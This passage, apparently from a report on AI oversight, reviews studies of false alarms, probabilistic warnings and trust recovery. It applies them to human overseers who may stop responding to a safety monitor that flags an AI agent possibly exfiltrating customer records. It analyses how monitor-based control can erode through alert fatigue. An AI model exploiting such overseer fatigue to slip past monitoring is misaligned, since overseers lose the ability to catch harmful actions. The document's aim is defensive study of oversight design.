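The pessimistic argument's fourth premise is that people treat false alarms as errors and respond less to the next alert. Experiments on forecasts cannot settle this, because a false alarm is less clearly an error than a bad forecast is. Researchers have studied the question directly with yes-or-no alarms in laboratories, tornado warnings in the United States and air raid sirens in Ukraine.

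The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who wrote the 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, ran the founding experiments on false alarms. He warned participants of a painful shock and then called it off. The science magazine Nautilus reports that every false alarm made participants trust the warnings less. But people can doubt a warning and still act on it, so later experiments measured what people did.

### What false alarms and misses each damage

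An overseer can act on a monitor's alerts (compliance) and assume there is no danger when it is silent (reliance). A false alarm is evidence about how far to trust the alerts, but it reveals little about whether the monitor misses dangers. A miss, in which an agent does damage that the monitor never flagged, shows the overseer that silence is not always safe. False alarms should therefore mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance.

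Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, tested both predictions online with members of the British public. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants had 500 points. They saw a forecast, which carried a warning if the stated chance of extreme weather was 60% or more, and then said how many points they would pay for protection. For the first nine seasons, one group got accurate forecasts, another got forecasts that led to many false alarms, and a third got forecasts that led to many misses. On average, 72% of warnings would come true in the accurate group and 43% in the false-alarm group. In the tenth season, everyone got accurate forecasts.

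People who had experienced many false alarms offered less for protection when a warning came, but their offers without a warning did not change. False alarms therefore reduced compliance with warnings but did not affect reliance on their absence. People who had experienced misses offered more without a warning, as expected, but they also offered more with one. All these effects were small compared with the effect of the stated probability.

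However, the participants had good reason to be wary, because the researchers had created the false alarms by overstating the risk. A season with a true 15% chance of extreme weather came with a forecast of 60%. Offering less is a sensible response to a system that exaggerates, which a calibrated monitor does not do.

### Responding as often as the alarms are true

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) had 138 students work on computer tasks while alarms went off. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, responding to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. About 10% responded to all or none. Making the alarms more urgent changed response rates only modestly.

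Matching is expensive when a miss costs much more than a false alarm, even though it may feel like a fair compromise. In the company's case, 8.3% of the year's 1,089 alerts are real. An overseer who matches will pause the agent at about 90 alerts, chosen more or less at random, and catch only seven or eight of the 90 flagged dangers. The year then costs about $4.72 million, compared with $1.59 million for pausing at every alert and $5 million for ignoring them all, so matching loses about 92% of what the monitor could save.

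If pausing is worthwhile for one alert, it is worthwhile for every alert that looks the same. Matching, which means responding to the same share of alerts as prove true, is a poor rule even for an overseer who only wants to be right as often as possible. Ignoring every alert would be correct 92% of the time, while matching would be correct 85%.

The rule does the most harm when danger is rare, because the share of flagged dangers that a matcher catches equals the alarm's precision, which falls as danger becomes rarer. That share is three quarters for the most reliable of Bliss's alarms and one in twelve for the company's monitor. An overseer who follows the rule could believe the 8.3% figure completely and still ignore eleven alerts in twelve, so better evidence that the monitor is accurate would not change the overseer's response.

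### Alarms that people can check

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments in which 256 students worked in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did sums to order chemicals while about six containers of the finished product went past each minute. A red light came on when the alarm system classified a container as faulty, and participants could send it for rework or let it pass.

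The alarm went off for 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers from 5% to 81% across groups, so that the same alarm was right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the times it went off. Participants practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw the alarm's exact record.

In the first experiment, participants could not check the containers. They complied with almost every alarm when 70% or 90% of alarms were true. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least nine in ten, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three complied with every alarm.

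The scoring made ignoring alarms a good idea, which may explain what looks like a strong cry-wolf effect. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, whether the error was a miss or a needless rework. With this cost-loss ratio of 50%, the best policy was to ignore every alarm when fewer than half were true, which also left more time for the sums. Most of the people who gave up on the alarms had worked this out, and those who responded to some of them lost points. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that misses usually do far more harm than false alarms in real workplaces. Their participants might have complied more if the penalty for a miss had been fifty times as large, although the weak effect of urgency in Bliss's experiment gives reason to doubt this.

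In the other three experiments, participants could check a container before deciding. The check was always accurate, but it took time away from their other work.

| Experiment | Participants | Checking | Usual response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Not possible | Ignored the alarm |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | Checked it |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | Checked it |
| 4 | 60 | Possible, but with a third task to do | Ignored it |

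The chance to check almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. In the second experiment, only two of the 32 people whose alarms were true 10% or 30% of the time ended up ignoring more than half of them. People with these alarms also made better decisions than people with more reliable ones. When 10% of alarms were true, 98% of responses to alarms were correct, compared with 82% when 70% were true, because people with the more reliable alarm more often complied without checking.

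All this checking reduced the number of orders people completed. Those whose alarms were true half the time or less averaged about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference, but adding a third task did. When 10% of alarms were true, people with three tasks ignored most of them, and three of the twelve ignored more than 90%. They still checked most often when 30% or 50% were true.

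People also seemed more afraid of missing a fault than of reworking a good container, although both errors counted equally in the scoring. When 90% of alarms were true, they often complied without checking and accepted the 10% risk of a needless rework. When only 10% were true, they checked nearly every alarm rather than ignore it and accept a 10% risk of missing a fault. This suggests that people with enough time lean towards caution, which counts against the pessimistic argument.

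The experiments also support separating compliance from reliance. In the first, people whose alarms were true 10%, 30% or 50% of the time all trusted the green light almost completely, despite very different numbers of false alarms. Misses had a much larger effect when people could check. In the second experiment, people hardly ever checked a green light that was right 98% of the time, but they checked about 40% of green lights that were right 93% of the time. The separation may not be complete. Manzey and colleagues cite other experiments in which false alarms also reduced reliance, and some participants in the gremlin experiment by Ugarov and colleagues doubted an all-clear that could not be wrong.

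### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). They estimate that when an area's ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. False alarms mattered about as much as how early the warning came. Simmons and Sutter conclude that forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

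For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people soon after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings in their counties and asked what they had done, because casualty figures cannot show whether people ignored the warnings. People were less likely to have protected themselves in counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. Trainor and colleagues estimated that a share ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any action and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter.

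However, these people did not seem to know that their warnings were often false. Nearly two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10, although more than half of the warnings in most of the areas were false. Once Trainor and colleagues adjusted for other differences, the actual false alarm ratio did not predict people's answers, and their answers did not predict whether they took action. False alarms seem unlikely to have destroyed people's trust if people did not notice them. Repeated false alarms might instead teach people to wait and see without forming an opinion about accuracy, or the counties with high ratios might differ in some other way. The results also call for caution because only 11% of the households sampled took part.

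Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, used a large regional survey to study responses to tornado warnings. People who thought the warnings were inaccurate had less trust in the National Weather Service, which issues them, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves. Respondents' opinions about accuracy partly reflected the warnings' actual record. But the warning in the survey was hypothetical, so the results may overstate how many people would ignore a real one.

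The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. On average, respondents thought 39% of tornado warnings in their area were false, while the true figure for their counties was about 87%. Neither the actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had acted on a past warning. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. Someone who put the ratio at 60% had about 17% higher odds of having acted than someone who put it at 40%.

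Believing that warnings are false probably doesn't make people take shelter. People who go down to the basement every time may have more false alarms to remember. The lack of an effect from the actual false alarm ratio is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the ratios were so similar across counties. About 30% of respondents lived in a county where every tornado warning in five years had been false, so the survey had few people with reliable warnings for comparison. The survey shows that many people keep responding when almost nine warnings in ten are false, but it cannot rule out that they would respond more if only half were false.

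Air traffic controllers get automatic alerts when two aircraft may come too close. Wickens and colleagues studied these alerts in 2009 and found no cry-wolf effect among controllers, even though many of the alerts were false. Controllers watch the same aircraft on their own screens, so they are more like the participants in Manzey's second experiment than like a family listening to a siren.

### Sirens and other public alerts

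The best recent data on what people do after an alert come from Ukraine. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) tracked 17 million mobile devices, minute by minute, around more than 3,000 air raid alerts between March and September 2022. At first, movement rose sharply in the minutes after an alert as people hurried to shelter, but by July the rise was much smaller.

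The response might have faded because people found better ways to shelter, so Van Dijcke and colleagues looked for signs of this. Early in the war, devices lost altitude after an alert, which suggests that their owners were going underground, but this later stopped too. Officials had also advised people to shelter indoors with at least two walls between them and the street, but the response faded just as much among devices that were away from home or on the move throughout the alert, whose owners were unlikely to be sheltering this way.

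Response also declined regardless of how accurate the alerts were, and it declined faster where people had recently spent more time under alert. Van Dijcke and colleagues conclude that people had alert fatigue, a loss of response caused by the number of alerts and the time spent under them. This seriously complicates the fourth premise, because an overseer might stop responding when there are too many alerts, even if most of them are real. In that case, a more precise monitor would help only if it also sent fewer alerts.

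The fatigue probably led to more deaths. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that responding to alerts prevented 35% to 45% of civilian casualties, and that people could have avoided a further 8% to 15% of casualties in the later months had they kept responding as they did at first. The decline was not inevitable, since the response was nearly twice as large on days when the government also sent a special nationwide message about Russian operations, and much larger near the front line.

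More than 40,000 sirens sounded across Ukraine in a little over two years, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Why some in Ukraine don't seek shelter during air raid alerts*. In June 2026, some people still ran for shelter while others ignored the sirens, Reuters reported in *After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child* (2026).

People can stop responding after far fewer alarms if none of them is ever real. In Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington state, a siren meant to warn of a dam failure upstream went off by mistake eight times in four years. The first time, in July 2020, a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed, and residents jammed the roads trying to get out. The mayor told Nautilus that he now drives to the evacuation site at each alarm and finds that "nobody's coming up". One resident said she would wait to find out whether the alarm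 was real, while others said the false alarms had left them better prepared. This is only one town, and its residents' doubts are reasonable because they have no evidence that the siren has ever gone off for a real dam failure.

### What separates the cases

Being able to verify the danger seems to matter most. It accounted for the difference between Manzey's first two experiments, and it is a plausible reason why the controllers kept responding. But checking may use up the time the warning was meant to provide. The Carnation resident could still be waiting for confirmation when the water arrives, and an AI agent could finish sending customer records while the overseer reads its log. The overseer can avoid this by pausing the agent before reading the log, but only if they are willing to accept the delay.

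People may also keep responding because it is little trouble. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, valued at $2.7 billion, or about $11.50 per person-hour. The counties in the survey by Lim and colleagues had about 12 or 13 warnings in five years, so a resident who sheltered every time would give up little. A Ukrainian who responded to every siren, by contrast, could lose several nights' sleep a month.

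People who respond to a false alarm can also feel foolish and think they have lost face, according to Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London. An overseer who has just stopped a colleague's work over a twentieth false alarm may feel the same.

A false alarm may do less damage if people see it as a near miss, meaning a real danger that happened not to strike. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a warning that was justified but did not come true, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched the ground. Another 35% described an unjustified warning, and some thought forecasters had lied. Mackie argues that people usually keep responding if they understand why an alarm was false, and compares a good warning to fire insurance, which is not a mistake just because the house doesn't burn down. Lim and colleagues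 found that people felt much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning, and no more anger.

There is little evidence that this explanation affects behaviour. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, people's definitions of a false alarm did not predict whether they protected themselves. Many of a monitor's false alarms would also be hard to present as near misses. A storm that produces no tornado is still dangerous, but an overseer who investigates an alert about stolen data and finds a routine backup learns that there was never any danger.

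How often alarms come may explain much of the rest. The people who kept responding to tornado warnings heard two or three a year, while the Ukrainians whose response faded might hear several in a week. The company's overseer gets about three alerts a day, and colleagues lose half a day's work each time the overseer acts on one. The overseer can check the agent's log, while most people who hear a siren have nothing similar to check. But the log helps only if the overseer has time to read it, and Manzey's participants went back to ignoring most of the least reliable alarms once they had one more task to do.

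## Warnings stated as probabilities

A siren or a tornado warning signals danger without giving a probability, so it looks wrong if no danger follows. The argument's fifth premise is that people judge an alert no more favorably when it includes a probability.

Logically, stating a warning as a probability should keep one false alarm from discrediting it. A single outcome can refute a forecast of 0% or 100%, but not one in between, and one harmless outcome is very weak evidence against a forecast of 8%. If an overseer initially thinks true rates of 8% and 1% are equally likely, one harmless alert should lower confidence in the 8% rate from 50% to 48%, while one real danger should raise it from 50% to 89%.

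### Scoring a series of forecasts

A long series of forecasts can show whether the stated probabilities are right. The simplest check is to group forecasts with similar probabilities and count how often the event happened. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, prepared forecasts for an experiment this way. On nights with a stated chance of frost between 10% and 16%, it froze about 11% of the time.

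Calibration is not the only thing that matters, because a monitor that gave every alert the same 8% could be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the worrying cases from the rest. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes account of both:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the danger was real and 0 if it was not, and a lower score is better. Suppose 8 of 100 alerts turn out to be real. Different forecasts for those alerts would score as follows:

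| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% every time | 0.920 |
| 50% every time | 0.250 |
| 0% every time | 0.080 |
| 1% every time | 0.079 |
| 8% every time | 0.074 |
| 30% for 20 alerts (6 real), 2.5% for the other 80 (2 real) | 0.062 |

The last forecaster scores best by being calibrated and picking out the riskier cases. The 8% forecaster only slightly beats the one who always gives 0%. When danger is rare, even a forecaster who always gives 0% gets a low score, so a company should compare its monitor's score with a constant forecast's score rather than with zero.

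After twenty harmless alerts, the overseer's record favours complacency. A constant forecast of 0% would have a perfect score, while the monitor's would be 0.0064. A single real danger would add 1 to the total for the 0% forecast and about 0.85 to the monitor's, a difference large enough to offset 24 harmless alerts. But the score won't show that the monitor was worth having until that danger occurs.

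### The wrong side of 50%

People seldom score forecasts this way. They often call a forecast wrong if it gave the actual outcome less than a 50% chance. By that rule, an 8% alert is wrong only when the danger is real, so the overseer would count all twenty harmless alerts as successes. This is almost the reverse of what the pessimistic argument predicts.

An alert that states a probability also interrupts people and suggests that they should act. An overseer who judges alerts by whether the pause was necessary will count nearly all of them as mistakes. This is unfair to a calibrated monitor and produces a cry-wolf effect.

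Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, studied how people judge an expert who gave a low probability to an event that then occurred. In the first of three online experiments, 291 people read about a volcano. An expert described the chance that lava would travel 3.5 km as "unlikely", as a "20% likelihood", or as both, with either the word or the number first. The lava then travelled further than 3.5 km. Participants rated their trust in the expert and how knowledgeable the expert seemed, before and after learning the outcome.

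The expert lost credibility in every group, least with "20% likelihood" alone and most with "unlikely" alone. "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" also hurt credibility more than the number alone. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that "unlikely" draws people's attention to the event not happening, so they are more surprised when it does. In a second experiment, about floods and forest fires, numbers again did better than the word, and a range of 10–30% did about as well as 20%.

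People judged forecasts less harshly when the forecasts included numbers, but still not fairly. In the third experiment, everyone saw a number or a range, yet on average they rated the forecast's correctness only around 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who were better with numbers gave somewhat higher ratings.

The format made no clear difference to whether participants said they would evacuate a city in the first experiment or buy home insurance in the others. These decisions were hypothetical, but the result suggests that a more credible forecaster does not necessarily get more compliance.

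All three experiments also tested a case closer to a miss than to a false alarm. In earlier work, Jenkins and colleagues found no difference between formats when a "likely" event failed to happen, and Jenkins and Harris (2018), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, describe the advantage of numbers as inconsistent for high probabilities. Stating a number may therefore help a monitor's reputation more when a disaster it gave an 8% chance happens than when a confident alarm proves false.

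### A probability or a recommendation

Bolton and Katok (2018) tested whether a probability changes what people do. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, they had 240 students play a game with real money. In each of 100 rounds, a student received 150 tokens and faced some chance of losing 100 of them. The student could remove the risk by paying a fixed cost, which was 25 tokens for half of the students and 75 for the rest. By the cost-loss rule, paying was worthwhile when the chance of a loss was above 25% for the first group and above 75% for the second.

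All the students knew that the chance of a loss would average 50%. With no other information, the best choice was to pay if protection cost 25 and to take the risk if it cost 75. At each cost, one group of 30 had only this average. A second group saw the exact probability in each round, a third saw a recommendation to pay or to take the risk, and a fourth saw both. The recommendation always followed the cost-loss rule, and students knew that following it would earn them the most money on average.

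The table gives the share of correct decisions, first in rounds where students should have departed from the default and then in rounds where they should have kept to it.

| Information | Depart, cost 75 | Depart, cost 25 | Keep, cost 75 | Keep, cost 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | 22% | 28% | 77% | 70% |
| Probability | 88% | 94% | 81% | 78% |
| Recommendation | 62% | 68% | 86% | 87% |
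| Both | 82% | 91% | 83% | 83% |

Probabilities were much better than recommendations alone at getting people to change course, while recommendations were somewhat better at keeping them on course. Giving people both worked nearly as well as the better option in each case.

The first column most resembles an alert, because students who would normally take the risk had a reason to protect themselves. Those who saw only a recommendation went against it in 38% of decisions, compared with 12% for those who saw the probability. In the second column, departing from the default meant going without protection, so its figures show responses to an all-clear.

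Bolton and Katok attribute much of the gap to the cry-wolf effect. A flat recommendation conveys more certainty than the forecaster has, so people lose faith in it when it turns out badly and fall back on the default. Consistent with this, each earlier wrong forecast reduced the odds of a justified departure from the default by about 10% for students with only a recommendation and by about 7% for students who could see a probability.

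However, Bolton and Katok counted a forecast as wrong whenever the other choice would have turned out better in that round. This includes misses, in which the forecast favoured taking the risk and the loss then happened. Their figures imply that the chances of a loss were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If so, roughly nine in ten of the wrong forecasts in the cost-75 groups were misses. The estimate therefore shows that bad outcomes make people less willing to act on a probability, but it is poor evidence about false alarms.

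Bolton and Katok tested whether people would be more forgiving of the recommendations if they knew where they came from, using another 118 students, all with a cost of 75. Some read a note that explained that the advice compared the cost of protection with the average loss and described how to work out that average. The explanation did not clearly increase the share of right decisions, while adding the probability again made people more likely to protect themselves when they should. The explanation did reduce the cry-wolf effect, but by less than the probability did, and giving both worked no better than giving the explanation alone.

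### Salting the roads

In a series of experiments supervised by Susan Joslyn, LeClerc found a similar pattern among psychology students at the University of Washington. Each student played the manager of a company that kept a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 winter nights, they could spend $1,000 of a virtual budget on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. On average, salting saved money when the chance of freezing was above about 17% ($1,000 divided by $6,000). Students who managed the budget well received a few real dollars.

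Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some also saw the chance of frost as a percentage, and others saw it as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". Another group got advice from a "Decision Support Aid", which the instructions described as an advanced computer system. It recommended salt whenever the chance of frost was at least 17%.

The results below are for the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts before the less accurate ones. The second column shows how far, on average, their decisions fell short of the best possible ones, calculated from the probabilities rather than from what actually happened.

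| Forecast | Avoidable cost per night | Trust (1 to 5) | Salted at 10–16% (not worth it) | Did not salt at 17–23% (worth it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 | 30% | 51% |
| With advice | $293 | 2.21 | 22% | 51% |
| With a percentage | $223 | 2.58 | 10% | 65% |
| With a frequency | $205 | 2.82 | 21% | 54% |

Students who saw a percentage or a frequency made better decisions overall and trusted the forecasts more than those who saw only a temperature. Their decisions also worsened less when the forecasts became less accurate. But among students who saw the inaccurate forecasts first, the format made no clear difference.

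The advice hardly helped, even though following it would have been the best policy. The computer recommended salt on 42 of the 60 nights with the more accurate forecasts, and on 25 of those 42 there was no freeze. Students followed the advice for an average of three nights before first going against it.

LeClerc then tried explaining the advice to a new group of students. Some read how the 17% threshold came from the cost and the penalty. Others read that the advice would pay off in the long run even though salt would often be unnecessary, much as a fair coin can land heads ten times in a row. Neither explanation clearly improved decisions or trust. In a further experiment, students who had both the advice and the chance of frost made better decisions than students who had only a temperature.

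The explanations may have failed because they were the same every night. Explaining the 17% rule can persuade someone that the advice is sound in general, but it doesn't help them distinguish a night with a 50% chance of frost from one with an 18% chance. Stating the probability does, and it also lets people apply their own tolerance for risk, which is LeClerc's preferred account of why it helps.

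### Fewer false alarms or more information

Designers who fear the cry-wolf effect can either raise the threshold for warnings or add a probability to them. LeClerc compared the two options in an experiment with 354 students. A $5,000 penalty moved the break-even point to 20%. The computer recommended salt at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of frost, depending on the group, and half of the students who received advice also saw the percentage. The table shows the average expected cost of the students' decisions.

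| Threshold for advice | Share of salt advice that was a false alarm | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, conclude that slightly reducing false alarms does little for compliance, while giving a probability improves both compliance and decisions. Students in their study who got no advice averaged $1,084 in costs, and perfect decisions would have cost $920. Raising the advice threshold from 20% to 30% saved $16 a night, which could easily be due to chance. Keeping the threshold at 20% and adding the probability saved $59, nearly half of the possible savings, and made students more likely to follow the advice.

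Raising the threshold cut the false-alarm share by only four percentage points, from 64% to 60%, which few people would notice over 60 nights. This experiment cannot show how overseers would respond to a much larger change, such as the drop from 92% to 62% that the company in the earlier example could achieve with a stricter monitor.

The experiment also doesn't show that the percentage made people more forgiving. Students who could tell a 45% night from a 21% night had better information, and would probably have decided better even if each false alarm annoyed them just as much. The reason may not matter to a company that only wants better decisions, but it matters for the fifth premise, because an overseer whose alerts all carry the same 8% can't use the percentage to tell one alert from another.

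### When the number looks too small

The last column of the road-salting table shows that when the chance of frost was just above the break-even point, students who saw a percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only a temperature. Although the percentage helped students avoid unnecessary salting, it made them less likely to salt when it was worthwhile.

From their own accounts, the students seem to have thought a 20% chance of frost was too low to act on. Of the 155 who saw a percentage or a frequency, only two described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. The minority who gave a cut-off for the percentage put it at about 31% on average, nearly double the correct figure.

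This mistake cost little in the experiment. At a 20% chance of frost, leaving the roads unsalted costs $1,200 on average, only $200 more than salting them. Students who saw percentages could therefore make more of these errors and still do better overall.

The game with tokens had the same result when protection cost 25 tokens and the chance of a loss was above 25%. Students given only a recommendation paid for protection 87% of the time, compared with 78% for students given a probability. Pausing an AI agent also disrupts little compared with the damage it may prevent, so this may be the more relevant comparison for an overseer, although paying was already the default for these students.

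LeClerc's experiment on rare events produced a much larger effect. Each of 286 students faced 60 winter nights, on one of which the temperature might fall to 0°F. Ordinary salt would not work in such cold, so students had to choose between spending $2,000 on a special salt and risking a $12,000 penalty. One group saw only the temperature forecast, another also saw the percentage chance of such cold, and a third saw how much greater the odds of it were than on a typical winter night.

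| Chance of 0°F or below | Bought special salt: temperature only | With a percentage | With odds compared to a typical night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

When the chance was 24%, fewer than one in five students who saw the percentage took the precaution, compared with about three in four who saw only a forecast of 3°F. Each group had only about 24 students, and each student faced the cold night once, but the gap is too large to be explained by random variation.

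LeClerc again puts the break-even point at 17%, which seems too high, and so treats the purchases at 10% as overreactions. On such a cold night the roads needed at least ordinary salt, so the special salt cost only $1,000 more, and any chance above about 8% of a $12,000 penalty justifies spending that. By this calculation, the special salt was worth buying in every row, and the students who saw percentages were wrong most of the time.

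These students could ignore the forecast without distrusting it, because they could fully believe a figure of 24% and still think it too low to act on. An overseer could treat an 8% alert the same way. The company should pause the agent at every such alert, but an overseer with a cut-off of around 30% would ignore them all, however strong the evidence that the monitor was calibrated.

### Forecasts that change and advisers who admit doubt

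A monitor may revise its estimate while an agent works, perhaps from 3% to 8% after the agent opens an unfamiliar file. Some forecasters worry that changes like this make them look unreliable. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, tested this with 398 students, who decided whether to close schools because of snow. For each of 130 decisions, they saw Monday and Tuesday forecasts of Wednesday's snow. Students lost 2 points for closing a school, or 6 if they left it open and at least six inches fell. Half the students also saw the chance of that much snow.

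Changes between the two forecasts slightly increased trust. Students also expected a wider range of outcomes after a big change and closed schools more often, so they seem to have taken the change as a sign of uncertainty. But the result may depend on the forecasts in this experiment, which came mainly from one real storm. Most of the changes were increases, and the actual snowfall was usually heavier than even the second forecast. In earlier experiments from the same laboratory, changes reduced trust, though by less than inaccuracy did.

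Errors did reduce trust, and here the experiment bears directly on the fifth premise. Each inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by 17% for students who saw only a number of inches, and by 13% for those who also saw a probability. The probability made people a little more forgiving, as Bolton and Katok similarly found. Students who saw probabilities also made slightly better decisions.

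People do not seem to mind uncertainty itself. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people made forecasts with the help of advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advice given as a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that people disliked a confident adviser adding "probably".

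In a follow-up, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that in all but one study, people leaned towards an adviser's forecast over their own when the adviser included a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value. This suggests that people would heed a monitor's warning of "8%" as readily as one of "danger", as long as the message did not include an apology for being unsure. But people in these studies were judging advice about uncertain events in general, and they did not have to stop a colleague's work because of it.

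Forecasts stated with certainty may have a small advantage until the first error. *Uncertainty Communication*, a working paper on inflation forecasts, reports that single-number forecasts at first shape people's expectations marginally more than those showing a range of outcomes. It calls this advantage fragile because expectations move sharply away from these forecasts after the forecaster makes a large error.

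### How close these experiments come to the overseer's alerts

The dangers in these experiments were common. In Bolton and Katok's game, the chance of a loss averaged 50%, and when protection cost 75, it was worth buying only if the forecast was above 75%. About one in eight warnings above that level would have been a false alarm, compared with eleven in twelve for the company's monitor. In LeClerc's false-alarm experiment, the chance of frost ranged from 8% to 51%. The closest match to an alert with an 8% chance of being right is the night that might reach 0°F, and stating the percentage did harm there.

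Nearly everyone also learned the outcome of each round within seconds, so they could check whether the probabilities were accurate, but the overseer may wait days for a real danger.

None of these experiments presented the forecaster as an AI system. Bolton and Katok called their recommendations "Advice", the experts in the stories by Jenkins and colleagues were human, and LeClerc's computer gave advice about salt. People may expect more precision from an AI system, or read more into its "8%" than into a forecaster's. But the studies that compared reactions to the same mistake by machines and by people found no consistent difference, so the size of the number is probably a bigger obstacle than its source.

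The probabilities in the road-salting and snow experiments were also accurate. Burgeno and Joslyn describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which the event happened half the time, whatever the forecast probability, and adding the probability to the forecast brought no benefit. The same could happen with a monitor whose probabilities are inaccurate for the company's own work.

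## How trust recovers after a mistake

The argument's sixth premise is that trust returns slowly. Whether it does depends on which effect of the mistakes has to fade. After a bad week of false alarms, an overseer may say they trust the monitor less, act on fewer of its alerts, and become worse at telling which alerts deserve attention. These three changes may fade at different speeds. For example, an overseer could rate their trust in the monitor at 3 out of 10 and still pause an agent at every alert.

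### A simple model of trust

Researchers often treat trust as a number between 0 and 1 that moves part of the way towards each outcome. A success moves it towards 1 and a failure moves it towards 0:

- after a success: new trust = trust + s × (1 − trust)
- after a failure: new trust = trust − f × trust

Here s and f are the sizes of the steps, and f is larger if people react more strongly to failures.

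Suppose trust starts at 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each failure removes 30% of current trust, and each success closes 5% of the gap between current trust and 1. One failure lowers trust to 0.56. The next success adds only about 0.02, and restoring the original level takes 16 successes in a row. These percentages are illustrative, not measured.

The company's overseer will almost never see 16 real alerts in a row, because about eleven false alarms come between one real alert and the next. Trust instead hovers around the level where the average rise equals the average fall. If p is the share of outcomes that are successes, that level is:

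settled trust = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When 8% of alerts are real, trust settles at about 1.4% with the steps in the example and at 8%, the true share, with equal steps. Suppose the overseer uses this level as the chance that an alert is real. Pausing an agent is worthwhile above 2%, so an overseer at 8% pauses every time and one at 1.4% never does. Trust settles below 2% only if a failure counts more than about four times as much as a success.

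The result also depends on what the overseer counts as a success. The monitor correctly passes nearly 99,000 safe runs a year. If the overseer counted those too, about 99% of outcomes would be successes, and trust would settle near 94% even with the same unequal steps. But hardly anyone notices when a monitor is correctly silent, and people seem to judge a system's alerts and its silences somewhat separately.

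### How large the steps are in people

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how trust changed after each recommendation from a computer. Their 75 participants tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. In each of 40 rounds, they chose between two pictures, saw the computer's recommendation, chose again and learned whether their final answer was right. They then rated their trust in the computer from 0 to 100. Ratings fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points after a wrong recommendation and rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points after a right one, depending on how the participant had done.

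The falls were nearly three times as large as the rises, but this is weaker evidence for the premise than it seems. Trust averaged about 70 at the end of the experiment, which left much more room to fall than to rise. From 70, a typical fall covers about 6% of the distance to 0 and a typical rise covers about 5% of the distance to 100, so the two steps are almost equal in the model's terms.

The final ratings suggest a somewhat bigger difference. Participants' trust ended at 57, 74 and 82 for computers that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. If trust had settled by then, a failure counted for about 1.4 to 2 times as much as a success.

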